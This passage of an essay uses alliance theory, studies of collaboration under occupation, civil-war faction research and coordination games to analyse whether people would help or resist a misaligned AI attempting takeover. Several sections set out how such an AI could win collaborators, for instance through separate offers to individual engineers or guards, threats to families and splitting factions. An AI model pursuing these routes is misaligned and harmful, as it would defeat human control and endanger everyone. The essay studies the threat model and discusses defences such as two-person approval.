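The inequality can include the value *v* that a person places on refusing, regardless of the outcome. Helping is then better only when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *v*. In the first example the left side was 0.26, so a *v* of 0.3 would make the accountant resist.

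People may also value the AI itself or its cause. In the last days of April 1945, about 300 French SS volunteers fought in Berlin for Germany, which had no chance of winning. Some believed in the cause, and others had probably done too much already to go home. Similarly, someone who saw the AI as a worthy successor to humanity, or loved it as a companion, might help it even if *p* was close to zero or its victory meant extinction. We could not identify these people in advance by calculating their chances of survival.

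Most people who put something else before their own survival put their families first, which can lead them either to resist the AI or to help it. A mother may resist because she cares what kind of world her children will live in. But if the AI threatens her children, *G* now includes their safety, and she may help it even though she would have given up her own life rather than help.

### Evidence from occupied societies

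People under military occupation have faced choices of this kind. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas studied the last year of the German occupation in the Argolid, a rural district of southern Greece. Communist-led partisans were fighting the Germans and their Greek militia allies. Using interviews, memoirs and court records, he worked out which side controlled each of 61 villages at different times, and who killed whom there. He graded control in five steps, from complete control by one side to complete control by the other, with an even contest in the middle.

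Kalyvas argued that most people collaborate with whichever side controls the place where they live, whatever their beliefs, because that side can protect them and punish them. Since people hide collaboration, he tested the argument by what it predicts about violence. An armed group that wants to kill particular opponents needs their neighbours to denounce them, which neighbours will do only where the group can protect them from revenge. Where the group has complete control, few opponents are left to denounce. Such killings should be most common where one side is dominant but not fully in control, and rare where the two are evenly matched. The villages of the Argolid largely fitted this pattern.

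In terms of the inequality, local control raises *G*. It also suggests that people may estimate *p* for their own village over the next few months, not for the whole war. Germany was clearly losing by the spring of 1944, yet Greeks were still joining the militias that fought on its side. A person deciding about an AI might likewise give more weight to who controls the local police, the payroll and the electricity supply than to any forecast about humanity. The evidence is limited because collaboration can also produce control, and a study of who died where cannot fully separate the two directions of causation.

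Kalyvas also argued that indiscriminate violence tends to be counterproductive. In December 1943 German troops shot almost every man and older boy they could find in the town of Kalavryta, in reprisal for partisans killing captured German soldiers. Obedience did not protect them. When an occupier kills people regardless of what they have done, *G* falls towards zero, as it does under extinction, and joining the partisans may even be safer.

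Occupied France shows that *G* need not be safety. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, examined France in detail because it was highly nationalistic, so the common view that nationalism produces resistance ought to hold there. Instead, the government that Marshal Philippe Pétain set up at Vichy collaborated, although it could have fought on in 1940 or broken with Germany later. Elites widely supported this policy, and most citizens passively went along with it. Both resisters and collaborators were nationalists, so nationalism cannot explain why some people resisted and others collaborated.

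Kocher and colleagues explain French collaboration with Germany by the state of the war and by politics at home. The nationalist right expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a way to suppress the French left. Its persecution of the left then drove people into the resistance. In terms of the inequality, the right saw a high *p* and a large *G*, though the gain was power over other French people. A single case cannot show how many would have collaborated for safety alone, but it suggests that an AI would not have to be popular, or even offer much, if one political camp believed the AI would win and help it against the other.

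Germany needed the French alive, however. It charged France 20 million reichsmarks a day for the costs of the occupation and took more than 600,000 French workers to its own factories and farms. Germany's dependence on the French gave them some bargaining power. When about 100,000 miners went on strike in northern France in 1941, the Germans arrested hundreds of them but also made some concessions. An AI would be in a similar position only while it depended on human labour. The cases of the Greek villages and Vichy are of little help in predicting how people would behave after an AI had replaced that labour.

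The nearest precedent is the German treatment of the Jews, whom the Nazis meant to kill whether or not they were useful. Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the Jewish administration of the ghetto at Łódź, gambled that the Germans would keep Jews alive if they worked for the war effort. The ghetto outlasted every other large one in occupied Poland, but in August 1944 the Germans emptied it and murdered most of the people who remained, including Rumkowski. In Warsaw the Germans deported more than 250,000 people to their deaths in the summer of 1942, and an uprising began in the ghetto the following April. Rachel Einwohner, in *Opportunity, Honor, and Action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943* (2003), found that the fighters acted once they had concluded that they would die in any case, and that they spoke of honour more than of victory. That is roughly what the inequality implies when *G* is zero.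 But most people in the ghetto became convinced that *G* was zero only after the deportations, when most of its inhabitants were already dead.

Hiding would also be different under an AI. In 1942 there were only about 3,000 German police in occupied France, and they relied on the French police and informers to find people. An AI with access to phones, cameras and bank records might need neither, and one that made the planet uninhabitable would not have to look for anyone. People hiding in occupied Europe were also waiting for the British, American and Soviet armies that were fighting their way towards them. If an AI defeated every government that opposed it, people in hiding would have no army to wait for.

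## Who decides for a group: armed factions, firms and movements

The accountant chooses only for herself, but alliance theory is about groups and treats each state as a single decision-maker. When Walt wrote that Iran balanced against the Soviet Union, he meant that its government settled on a policy and its soldiers and diplomats carried it out. Describing a group this way does little harm if someone has the authority to decide for it and most members then do their part, but it is misleading if an outsider can get what it wants by dealing with members without the leader's knowledge.

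As long as the law works, a firm with a chief executive is fairly close to a single decision-maker. The chief executive can sign a contract that binds the whole firm, and a court will enforce it even if most of the staff object. Employees who disagree can resign, but the patents, buildings and bank accounts stay with the firm. This control is weaker in a firm whose value lies mainly in its people. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

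The commander of an armed faction has no court to enforce orders, but can pay, promote and punish fighters. Fighters who disagree may desert, often with their weapons. A movement is the least like a single decision-maker, because its best-known figures can call for a strike or a boycott but nobody has to take part.

If an AI made the law unenforceable, an armed faction would become more unified than a firm or a movement, because a commander's power, unlike a chief executive's, never depended on courts.

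Even where one person clearly decides, that person's interests may differ from the group's. Steven David's *Explaining Third World Alignment* (1991), for example, describes leaders who aligned with hostile powers to protect themselves.

### How armed factions choose allies

Factions in a civil war are the best available test of whether alliance theory works below the level of the state, because they live in anarchy and a bad choice of ally can destroy them. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), the political scientist Fotini Christia developed a theory of how they choose allies, starting from the same assumptions as Waltz.

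Christia assumes that a faction wants to be on the winning side and to hold as much power as possible after the war. Together, these aims favour a minimum winning coalition, an alliance just large enough to win, so that as few members as possible share the gains.

Suppose factions A, B and C have 45, 30 and 25 per cent of a country's fighting strength. Any alliance with more than half will win, and the winners divide power in proportion to their strength. C would get 36 per cent of the power as A's ally, but 45 per cent as B's. B would get 40 per cent as A's ally, but 55 per cent as C's. B and C therefore prefer each other as allies, which leaves A, the strongest faction, without an ally.

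B and C have another reason to avoid A, which is the fear that it would not share power after the war as it had promised, when nobody could make it do so. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will be able to break its promise later and gain by doing so. C would face a partner nearly twice its size if it won alongside A, but one almost equal to it if it won alongside B.

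Now suppose that B takes territory from A, so that A has 25 per cent of the strength, B has 50 and C still has 25. C is on the winning side, but B is now twice as strong as C and could turn on it once A is beaten. C may do better to join A, since the two would be equal partners and together would match B's strength. In Christia's theory, alliances tend to break as they near victory because success makes the strongest member dangerous to the others. Unless one faction is strong enough to win alone, the war becomes a series of defections. Factions will join a likely winner, but only if they have a credible guarantee that it will not strip them of power afterwards.

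Christia then applies similar reasoning inside each faction. A faction usually contains subgroups that existed before the war and that come from different regions or have rival leaders. These subgroups normally stay together because their leaders trust each other more than they trust outside allies, and because the faction can punish disloyalty. But a defeat usually hurts some subgroups more than others, and those that lose most begin to doubt that the leadership can protect them. They may join the enemy, fight on their own or seize control of the faction. Any of these actions changes the balance of strength, which leads other factions to reconsider their alliances.

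If A were a misaligned AI and B and C were human factions, the theory would predict that B and C would combine against A at first, but that C might rescue A just as the human side was about to win. C would do this only if it believed a surviving AI would leave C something, so the danger is smaller if C expects an AI victory to kill everyone.

Allies who distrust each other may still fight well, but an alliance can also win less often than its share of the resources suggests. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) models three players who divide their resources between fighting and production. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on fighting, and the winner takes whatever the loser did not spend on fighting. If each player starts with a third of the resources and two of them ally, the allies together spend 16/81 of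 all resources on fighting, while the third player spends 20/81. The allies own two-thirds of the resources but have only a 4/9 chance of winning, because each leaves some of the fighting to the other.

When allies expect to quarrel later, each commits more resources and passes the buck less, so they are more likely to win. The weaker ally also has to spend a larger share of its resources. Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies. On this model, human factions could oppose an AI effectively without trusting one another, though their alliance would be less likely to last.

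### Afghanistan, Bosnia and 53 wars

Christia developed the theory from the war among Afghan factions between 1992 and 1998. She interviewed former commanders and used Soviet maps to trace who held which territory. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek general, allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and later became his enemy. The Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought against the Pashtun leader Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and later fought beside him. In her chapter *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, Christia (2012) concludes that these changes of side decided major outcomes more than the fighting did.

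In May 1997 Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek commander in the Northern Alliance, agreed to share power with the Taliban, and they marched into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. The arrangement lasted two days. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, Malik realised that his group would have less power than he had hoped, so he joined two other ethnic groups in the area and drove the Taliban out. He had just overthrown Dostum, his superior, so the episode includes a split within a faction as well as two changes of side.

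Bosnia was a harder test. Religion was the one notable division between its three main groups, Serbs, Croats and Muslims. Christia (2012), in *The Bosnian Civil War, 1992–1995*, points out that if identity determined alliances anywhere, it should have done so there. Muslims and Croats began the war as allies against the stronger Serbs, fought each other in 1993 and joined forces again in 1994. Muslims also fought each other in the Bihać area, where the businessman Fikret Abdić broke with the government in Sarajevo in 1993 and his followers fought its army with Serb support.

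Christia studied 53 civil wars that each had more than two sides and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Alliances changed at least once in 45 of them and at least three times in 27. The average war had one change about every three years. In the average war, about 46 per cent of the original factions split or were taken over from within. Only six wars had no splits or internal takeovers.

These figures are strong evidence that ethnicity and religion do not fix who fights whom, because neither changes that fast. They do not by themselves show that power explains the changes. Christia predicts, more specifically, that alliances shift most often where strength is fairly even, as in Lebanon, and less often where a strong government faces weaker rebels, as in Guatemala. She reports that the wider set of wars supports this prediction.

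*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Christia's book and her reply. Costantino Pischedda objected that a small setback can defeat an alliance that is just large enough to win. He argued that the theory neglects how leaving an oversized alliance prolongs the war and raises the risk of losing it. Christia answered that a weak faction must weigh these drawbacks against the risk that a victorious partner will destroy it.

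Pischedda also thought that Bosnia fitted the theory badly. The Serbs were even stronger in 1993 than at the start of the war, so Muslims and Croats should have stayed allied. Christia explains the split by arguing that regional balances of strength mattered more by then, but Pischedda replied that she gives no rule for when to look at the region instead of the country. The Muslim-Croat reconciliation of 1994 owed much to American pressure. Singer's warning about moving between levels of analysis applies here, because a theory is hard to disprove if its level of analysis can be changed after the event.

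Several weak rebel groups have fought each other even while a much stronger government was fighting them all. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front destroyed a rival movement in the 1950s, when it had 15,000 to 20,000 regular fighters against the 400,000 troops France had sent. Christia replied that her theory is probabilistic and predicts only that alliances will change less often in such wars. Even so, Algeria gives some reason to doubt that a powerful AI would unite its opponents, because a faction may think it has to dominate its own side before it can fight the main enemy.

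### What decides who allies with whom

Christia argues that leaders choose allies based on power, then look for something they have in common to justify the choice. Later research gives shared beliefs a larger role. In *Networks of Cooperation*, Gade, Gabbay and colleagues (2019) studied rebels in Syria between July 2012 and June 2015. They collected more than 9,000 claims of attacks from the groups' own statements and identified the joint operations. Their main analysis covers 31 groups with 376 cooperative ties.

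The researchers scored each group from 1 to 5 on how far it saw the war as Sunnis against Shiites and Alawites, how closely it followed a puritanical form of Islam, and how far it wanted to change Syria's borders. Groups with similar average scores cooperated more, even after the researchers allowed for where the groups operated. In a simulation based on the results, each additional point of difference between two groups' average scores made cooperation about 14 per cent less likely on average. The effect of size was inconsistent, and having the same foreign sponsor made no clear difference.

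In a further test, groups tended to cooperate with those that shared their views on the enemy and on borders, but there was no such pattern for religious doctrine. Groups in the middle of the range also worked with both extremes, which rarely worked with each other. If this holds more widely, people who agreed that an AI was the main danger might oppose it together without agreeing on what should replace it.

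The study covers only Syria's war, which had an unusually large number of groups, and it measures cooperation in particular attacks, which demands less than a formal alliance. A companion study, *Fratricide in Rebel Movements* (Gade, Hafez and Gabbay, 2019), found that Syrian groups were more likely to fight each other if they were far apart in ideology or size. Russia's intervention in 2015 turned the war against the rebels without uniting them. But Schwab's *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes how groups that had often fought each other cooperated in late 2024 to overthrow Bashar al-Assad's government. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the offensive. So ideological distance made cooperation less likely but did not rule it out.

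Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a similar idea on 665 pairs of rebel groups that fought the same government at some time between 1946 and 2015. They examined whether both groups claimed to fight for the same ideological community, such as exploited workers and peasants, or for the same ethnic community. The average predicted probability of an alliance in a given year was 0.40 for pairs with a shared ideological community and 0.24 for pairs without one. A shared ethnic community raised the probability by only about 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

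Balcells and colleagues attribute the difference to competition for supporters. Two groups from the same ethnic community have similar aims, but either can take over the other's recruits and informants by destroying it. For example, two Eritrean liberation fronts cooperated against Ethiopia in the late 1970s, but when Ethiopian attacks eased in 1980, the stronger one crushed the other. They argue that ideological supporters are harder to take over, so groups that share an ideology have less to fear from each other. These groups were also more likely to form public alliances with a name and common institutions, while ethnic allies mostly cooperated informally.

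A government might also cause these patterns by threatening or rewarding groups separately. Balcells and colleagues tested this by checking whether groups from the same ethnic community cooperated less when they faced richer governments with larger armies. If anything, they cooperated more. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a coalition together against an AI, but a government's wealth and troop numbers are poor measures of how skilfully it divides its enemies.

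In *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, Lee Seymour (2014) puts more weight on local rivalry and on patronage, the exchange of rewards for support. As Balcells and colleagues summarise his work, he studied wars with weak states and shallow ethnic and ideological divisions, where factions changed sides to get help against local competitors, or for cash, land titles and control of valuable resources. One of many examples from Sudan, his main case, is Riek Machar, who broke with the leadership of the southern rebels in 1991, signed an agreement with the government in 1997 and received a senior post, then rejoined the rebels in 2002.

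Some of this disagreement arises because the studies explain different things. Christia mainly studies when alliances change, while Gade and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues study which groups cooperate. Beliefs can affect the choice of partners even if they change too slowly to explain a switch that lasts two days. The evidence that shared ideology shapes this choice is more persuasive, because it appears both in detailed data from Syria and in a comparison across 70 years. Power and patronage better explain the timing of defections. An AI seeking allies among armed factions would therefore have the best chance with those that had just lost ground to other humans, and a worse chance with those that had defined themselves by opposing it.

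A few leaders refuse to switch sides even when their position is bad. Massoud kept fighting the Taliban after many of his allies had fled or joined them. Paul Staniland, another of Christia's reviewers, cited him as a case that a theory of pure power-seeking cannot easily explain.

### When fighters do not follow

All of these studies have to decide whose choices to count. Christia chose factions and their subgroups, the smallest units that she thought could explain the changes of alliance. In a later chapter of her book, *The Theory at the Commander Level in Afghanistan, 1978–1998* (2012), she tested whether the same reasoning held for individual wartime commanders. She found that it largely did, and that local actors in Afghanistan mostly followed their group's line. Treating the leadership as a single decision-maker was therefore a fair approximation for many Afghan factions.

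It worked less well in Sri Lanka. In 2004 Colonel Karuna, who commanded the Tamil Tigers in the east, broke with their leadership and later sided with the government. Eastern Tamils had supplied more fighters than northerners and suffered more casualties, yet had less say in the leadership. The split fits Christia's theory well, since the theory predicts that a subgroup will break away when it bears more than its share of the losses. But many of Karuna's own fighters would not go with him. Zachariah Mampilly, who was in eastern Sri Lanka at the time, describes in the roundtable how Tamils from the east killed one another on opposite sides of the split. In southern Sudan too, fighters deserted commanders who had aligned with the government, even when they could see the tactical reasons for it.

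Christia replied that leaders have wide latitude to manipulate their followers, and that some desertion does not refute a theory about when leaders realign. That is a reasonable defence of her theory, but it is less helpful for estimating how much strength a defecting leader brings. Karuna's break still damaged the Tigers badly, and the army defeated them completely in 2009. An outsider may gain a great deal by splitting a faction even if few of the fighters join the outsider.

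### Firms and the landscape model

Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett (1993), in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation*, proposed a model of how actors sort themselves into two camps that can apply to firms as well as states. Every pair of actors has a compatibility *c*, which is positive if the two get on and negative if they have reasons for conflict. Every actor also has a size *s*. The model gives each possible division into camps an "energy":

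*E* = Σ *sᵢ sⱼ cᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ*

The sum covers every pair of actors *i* and *j*, and *d* is 0 if the two are in the same camp and 1 if they are not. Separating friends raises the energy, and separating enemies lowers it. Actors change camps one at a time when they would be better placed in the other camp, and every such move lowers the energy. The moves stop at a local minimum, where no actor would gain by switching. A landscape may have several local minima, so the outcome can depend on where the actors start.

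Take three firms of size 3, 2 and 1 that are all rivals, so *c* = −1 for every pair. If the two smaller firms combine, the energy is −6 − 3 = −9. If the smallest joins the largest instead, the energy is higher, at −6 − 2 = −8, and the smallest would rather move. The two smaller firms therefore balance against the largest. Now suppose the smallest firm depends on the largest for its business, so *c* = +1 for that pair. If the two smaller firms combine, the energy is −6 + 3 = −3, but if the smallest joins the largest, it is still −8. The smallest firm therefore bandwagons, although the firms' sizes haven't changed. A firm that sells to an AI company, or runs on its systems, may be in the same position.

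Axelrod and Bennett applied the model to 17 European states before the Second World War. They estimated how compatible the states were in 1936 from factors such as border disputes, religion, type of government and past wars, and measured size by an index of national strength. Of the 65,536 ways to divide the states into two camps, only two were local minima. One matched the wartime sides of all the states except Poland and Portugal. The other set the Soviet Union and a few neighbours against nearly everyone else.

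*Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (Axelrod and four colleagues, 1995) then applied a version of the model to firms. In 1988 computer makers were divided over which version of the Unix operating system should become the standard. AT&T, which owned Unix, had formed a partnership with Sun Microsystems, and several rivals responded by founding a competing alliance. The researchers assumed that a firm prefers a large alliance, because a standard is worth more if many firms use it, but dislikes allying with rivals, especially close ones. For nine firms, the model again produced two stable outcomes, one of which placed every firm correctly except IBM.

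The success with states is more impressive than the success with firms. Someone who divided the actors at random, with two tries, would do as well about 1 time in 213 for the states but about 1 time in 13 for the firms. In both cases the researchers also knew the outcome when they chose what to measure. The Unix study still shows that firms sometimes combine against a strong rival partnership, and that treating each firm as a single decision-maker can work when management makes and announces the decision. Most of the staff had no reason to sabotage a choice of operating system, but a decision to help a misaligned AI might divide them much more.

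Compatibility can also change faster than the model allows. By 1993 Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, which threatened to take customers from both Unix camps. In response, leading firms from each camp began to work on common standards, and the two alliances merged the next year. But a firm that profits from an AI's rise may not see the AI as a competitor until it is too late to oppose it.

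### Movements

Before 1914 Europe's socialist parties had repeatedly promised to oppose a war between the great powers, but when war came most of them supported their own governments. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had sounded out Social Democrats in private and learned that they planned no strikes. The French government had a list of labour activists to arrest if war broke out, but decided not to use it, and the activists' unions backed the war effort. Neither government needed to negotiate with the international movement as a whole, and no one could have made an agreement on the movement's behalf.

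It can therefore be more useful to ask what makes separate organisations act together than whether a movement will balance. Nella Van Dyke's *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (2003) examined when groups protested jointly, using records of 2,644 left-wing protests at nine American colleges between 1930 and 1990. Local threats, such as a hostile decision by a college's administration, brought together groups within the same movement. Larger threats that affected many constituencies brought together groups from different movements, such as peace campaigners and civil rights activists. Organisations that worked on several issues also made such coalitions more likely.

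This supports Walt's view that threats produce balancing, and it suggests that the breadth of a threat matters as well as its severity. If an AI put only translators out of work, the most likely result would be a coalition of translators' groups. A danger that unions, churches and parents' organisations all saw as a threat to themselves could produce a much wider one. But the students were protesting together, often for a day, which demands much less than a lasting alliance, and most of their opponents could not do them serious harm. We also cannot tell from Van Dyke's data how such coalitions would fare if their opponent could reward or punish the participants one by one. A further problem is how large numbers of people coordinate without a leader.

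### Separate offers

An AI that wanted a group's help could approach members without going through the leader, which matters if it needs only a few of them. One employee is enough to supply a password, for example. But if the AI wants a factory to produce chips for years, it needs managers, engineers and suppliers to work together, and it will probably have to deal with whoever runs the firm.

Suppose any one of five engineers could give the AI access to a computer system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to do so. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With 50 engineers, it is over 99 per cent. In both cases, management opposes the AI and about nine-tenths of the engineers would refuse to help it. Someone could therefore correctly predict that the firm's policy would be to balance against the AI, but wrongly conclude that the AI could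 not get access through the firm's staff.

A firm can protect itself by requiring two people to approve anything dangerous, much as American missile crews need two officers to launch. In the example with five engineers, the chance that at least two would agree is about 8 per cent. The rule helps less if the engineers influence one another, or if the AI can find the willing ones and put them in touch.

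Separate offers also change what each person has to weigh. A leader who takes a large faction over to the AI may change which side wins, and so has to consider what an AI victory would do to everyone in the faction. A guard or an engineer can usually assume that their choice won't affect the result. The comparison of *pG* with (1 − *p*)*L* then describes their choice quite well, and the AI has to offer only enough to outweigh one person's risk. A group may therefore contain many people who would each accept a modest offer, even if its leader would refuse any offer.

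States have long tried to win over their enemies' members in this way. In Iraq's Anbar province, American forces worked with Sunni tribal leaders and local insurgents who had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and violence there fell sharply. The Americans did not have to make peace with the whole insurgency. But they needed officers, interpreters and time to find discontented people, gain their trust and pay them. An AI that could hold thousands of private conversations at once would need far fewer people and much less time, and could make a different offer to each person.

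An AI that won over a group's leader might not gain the whole group. A chief executive could give it everything the firm legally controls for as long as courts enforce the firm's rights, though staff might leave, as OpenAI's threatened to. A commander would bring some of the fighters, but perhaps not very many, as Karuna found. The most famous person in a movement might bring nobody else.

A firm can therefore reasonably count as a single chooser when the question is what it will buy, sell or build under a functioning legal system. A disciplined faction can also count as a single chooser when the question is whom it will fight, unless it has just suffered a defeat that fell mainly on one part of it. For a movement, the useful unit is usually the member organisation or the individual. When one insider can carry out an act alone, the unit is that insider, whatever kind of group they belong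 to.

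## From a few states to millions of people

The United States' entry into the First World War in April 1917 made an Allied victory much more likely. More than four million Americans served, and hardly any of them would have changed the result by staying at home. Alliance theory explains the choices of governments, which can decide wars, but a person who resists an AI alongside millions of others will almost never decide the outcome. That changes what the person has reason to do.

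### How often one choice decides the outcome

An actor is pivotal if its own choice changes which side wins. Suppose five equally strong states face an AI and will stop it if at least three oppose it. A given state is pivotal when exactly two of the other four oppose the AI. If each of those four opposes it independently with probability 1/2, their choices can combine in 16 equally likely ways, and exactly two states oppose the AI in 6 of them. The chance of being pivotal is 6/16, or 0.375.

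If the five states are replaced with 1,000,001 people and a majority of them has to resist, one person is pivotal only if the other million split exactly in half. For a large even number *n* of other people, the chance of this is approximately √(2/(π*n*)), or about 0.0008 here. One of the five states should oppose the AI if stopping it is worth at least 2.7 times what the state would lose by opposing. For a person who cares only about herself, stopping the AI would have to be worth about 1,250 times what she would lose.

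Even 0.0008 is a high estimate, because it assumes each person is exactly as likely to resist as not. If the probability of resisting is 0.49, the state's chance of being pivotal barely changes, while the person's falls to about one in 10⁹⁰. In practice nobody knows the probability. Someone who thought every value between 0 and 1 equally likely would put the chance of being pivotal at one in five for the state and one in 1,000,001 for the person.

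An unselfish person could still find resistance worthwhile. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people saves one person on average, and many people would make some sacrifice for that. The figures also rest on the assumption that people are interchangeable. An engineer who can cut the power to an AI's computers may decide the outcome, whatever others do.

### Buck-passing on a mass scale

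In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often do nothing to advance it. Anything that serves a whole group is a public good, which nobody can feasibly withhold from members who did not contribute. Stopping an AI takeover would be a public good, because people who stayed at home would be as free afterwards as those who fought. They would also have run less risk, so each person has a reason to "free-ride" by leaving the fighting to others, which is buck-passing by millions of people instead of a few governments.

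States have more reason than individuals to fear the consequences of leaving resistance to others. Stalin left Britain and France to fight Germany in 1939, and partly as a result, the Soviet Union later faced the German army with no major ally fighting on the continent. One person who stays out doesn't noticeably weaken the resistance, so they have no reason to expect that choice to hurt them later.

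Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups that offer selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for people who don't. Oliver (1980), in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, explains that rewards are more efficient when only a few people have to contribute. For example, an arts fund that needs help from 5 per cent of the population can print its donors' names in a programme. Penalties are more efficient when nearly everyone has to contribute, because if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. This is why strikers threaten strikebreakers. By the same logic, a resistance that needed a few saboteurs could honour them, but a general refusal to work for an AI would probably need penalties.

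Someone has to supply the incentives, and doing so is itself a contribution to the public good, so some of Olson's critics concluded that selective incentives cannot solve the problem. Oliver answers that using an incentive may be rational even when contributing directly is not. For instance, shunning a neighbour who guards the AI's buildings is much easier and safer than attacking the buildings.

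Olson also thought that larger groups were less likely to act. Later work that Oliver summarises found that this depends on how costs and benefits change with group size. Olson's argument suits goods that grow a little with each contribution better than "lumpy" goods, which a group obtains whole or not at all. Stopping an AI is lumpy, because a partly stopped AI may still win. A contribution to a lumpy good can be worth making if it completes the total, so each person's decision depends heavily on what they expect the others to do.

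### A game of regime change

Economists have studied such expectations in models of speculators attacking a currency, depositors running on a bank and citizens rising against a dictator. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) analyses a general version of these models, in which we can put an AI in the dictator's place.

A very large number of people each decide whether to resist. The AI's strength, *θ*, is the share of them who must resist for the resistance to succeed. Anyone who does not resist receives 0. Anyone who resists pays a cost *c*, between 0 and 1, and receives 1 if the resistance succeeds. A resister therefore ends up with 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure, so resisting is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least *c*. (In the terms used earlier for the accountant, *c* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 0.29.)

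If everyone knew *θ* exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, or outcomes in which no one would gain by acting differently alone. Either everyone would resist and win, or nobody would resist. We could not use the model to predict which of the two to expect.

Angeletos and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that each person has a slightly inaccurate private estimate *x* of the AI's strength. The estimates vary around the true *θ* in a bell curve with precision *β*, so a higher *β* means smaller errors. Suppose that people resist if their estimate is no higher than some cutoff *x̂*, and call the strongest AI that they can then defeat *θ̂*. Against an AI of exactly that strength, the share of people with estimates below the cutoff is just enough to win:

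*θ̂* = Φ(√*β* (*x̂* − *θ̂*)).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Someone whose estimate is exactly *x̂* must be undecided, and so must put the chance of success at *c*. If people had no opinion about *θ* before forming their estimates (a "flat prior"), this person's beliefs about *θ* follow a bell curve centred on *x̂*, which gives

1 − Φ(√*β* (*x̂* − *θ̂*)) = *c*.

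By the first equation, the Φ term equals *θ̂*. Therefore 1 − *θ̂* = *c*, and

*θ̂* = 1 − *c*.

With a flat prior, this holds no matter how precise the estimates are. If people have a prior opinion about *θ*, the limit approaches 1 − *c* as their private estimates become more precise.

This result holds because a person at the cutoff has no idea whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower than hers, so she thinks every share of resisters from none to all is equally likely. She therefore puts the chance that the share reaches *θ̂* at 1 − *θ̂*, and she is undecided when this equals *c*.

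Let *c* be 0.7. Dispersed people, each deciding alone, defeat the AI only if its strength *θ* is below 0.3. A single actor with the same total strength as these people, such as a government that could order everyone to resist, wins up to *θ* = 1. When *θ* is between 0.3 and 1, the same people with the same weapons win only if they act under one command.

Suppose *θ* is 0.5 and everyone's estimate of it is very close to 0.5. Nobody resists, even though they all know that half of them would be enough. The reasoning starts with a person whose estimate is just under 1. She would need nearly everyone to join her, so she stays at home. Someone with a slightly lower estimate expects many others to have higher ones and stay at home, so he stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates, down to 0.3, where the chance that enough others will resist is 0.7.

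Anything that makes resistance safer raises the limit. If *c* fell from 0.7 to 0.4, dispersed people could defeat an AI of strength up to 0.6. An AI that could quickly identify and punish resisters would raise *c*.

A failed attempt makes the next one harder. In the many-round version of the game, people who see that the AI has survived learn that it was too strong for the previous attempt. Nobody resisting again is then always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if no new information arrives. Fresh private information can make another attempt possible, so periods of calm may alternate with periods when a large attack is possible. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, similarly finds that once a regime has survived one coup attempt, military officers may refrain from another however dissatisfied they become. A premature rising against an AI could therefore protect it from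 a later and more popular one. In the basic model *θ* stays the same while people wait, but a real AI might grow stronger in that time.

The model has a weakness that makes it too optimistic about resistance, which is that it pays only those who resist. Suppose instead that everyone receives a share *k* of the benefit of success, including those who stayed at home. Resisting then adds only 1 − *k* to what a person gets from success, and she resists only if its probability is at least *c*/(1 − *k*). The limit becomes

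*θ̂* = 1 − *c*/(1 − *k*).

With *c* at 0.7 and *k* at 0.2, dispersed people can defeat only an AI weaker than 0.125. At *k* = 0.3, the limit is zero and nobody resists. Nearly everyone would be free if an AI were defeated, so in reality *k* is probably closer to 1 than to 0.3. People sometimes rise against dictators under these conditions, which suggests that many of them gain something from resisting itself, such as self-respect, the company of friends, or office in the next government.

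### Hidden opposition and sudden cascades

In that game everyone chooses at the same moment, but in a real uprising people watch one another and join at different times. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) builds a theory of revolutions on this fact. Each person has a private preference between the government and the opposition, and chooses which to support in public. Supporting a side does more for a person's reputation the more supporters that side already has. Supporting the side they privately dislike damages their integrity. Kuran leaves out how much people value the political outcome, because no ordinary person's support noticeably affects it.

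How people weigh reputation against integrity determines how many others must act before they will. Suppose ten people all dislike an AI's growing power. One will protest alone, another will protest once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for nine. All ten end up protesting. But if the person who was waiting for one waits for two instead, only the first person protests, even though opinion in the group has barely changed. *Power Lies Trembling*, Richard Ngo's review essay on coups and conformity, explains such threshold models by graphing how many people would act for each number already acting.

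Outsiders can't see tipping points, so revolutions take nearly everyone by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran for good, CIA analysts judged the country an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The Tsar fell within two months. *Now out of Never* applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their opposition had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility".

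Surveys have also found that people misjudge one another's views. In a 1970s study, described in a later book by Kuran that Ngo quotes, 18 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47 per cent believed that most white Americans did.

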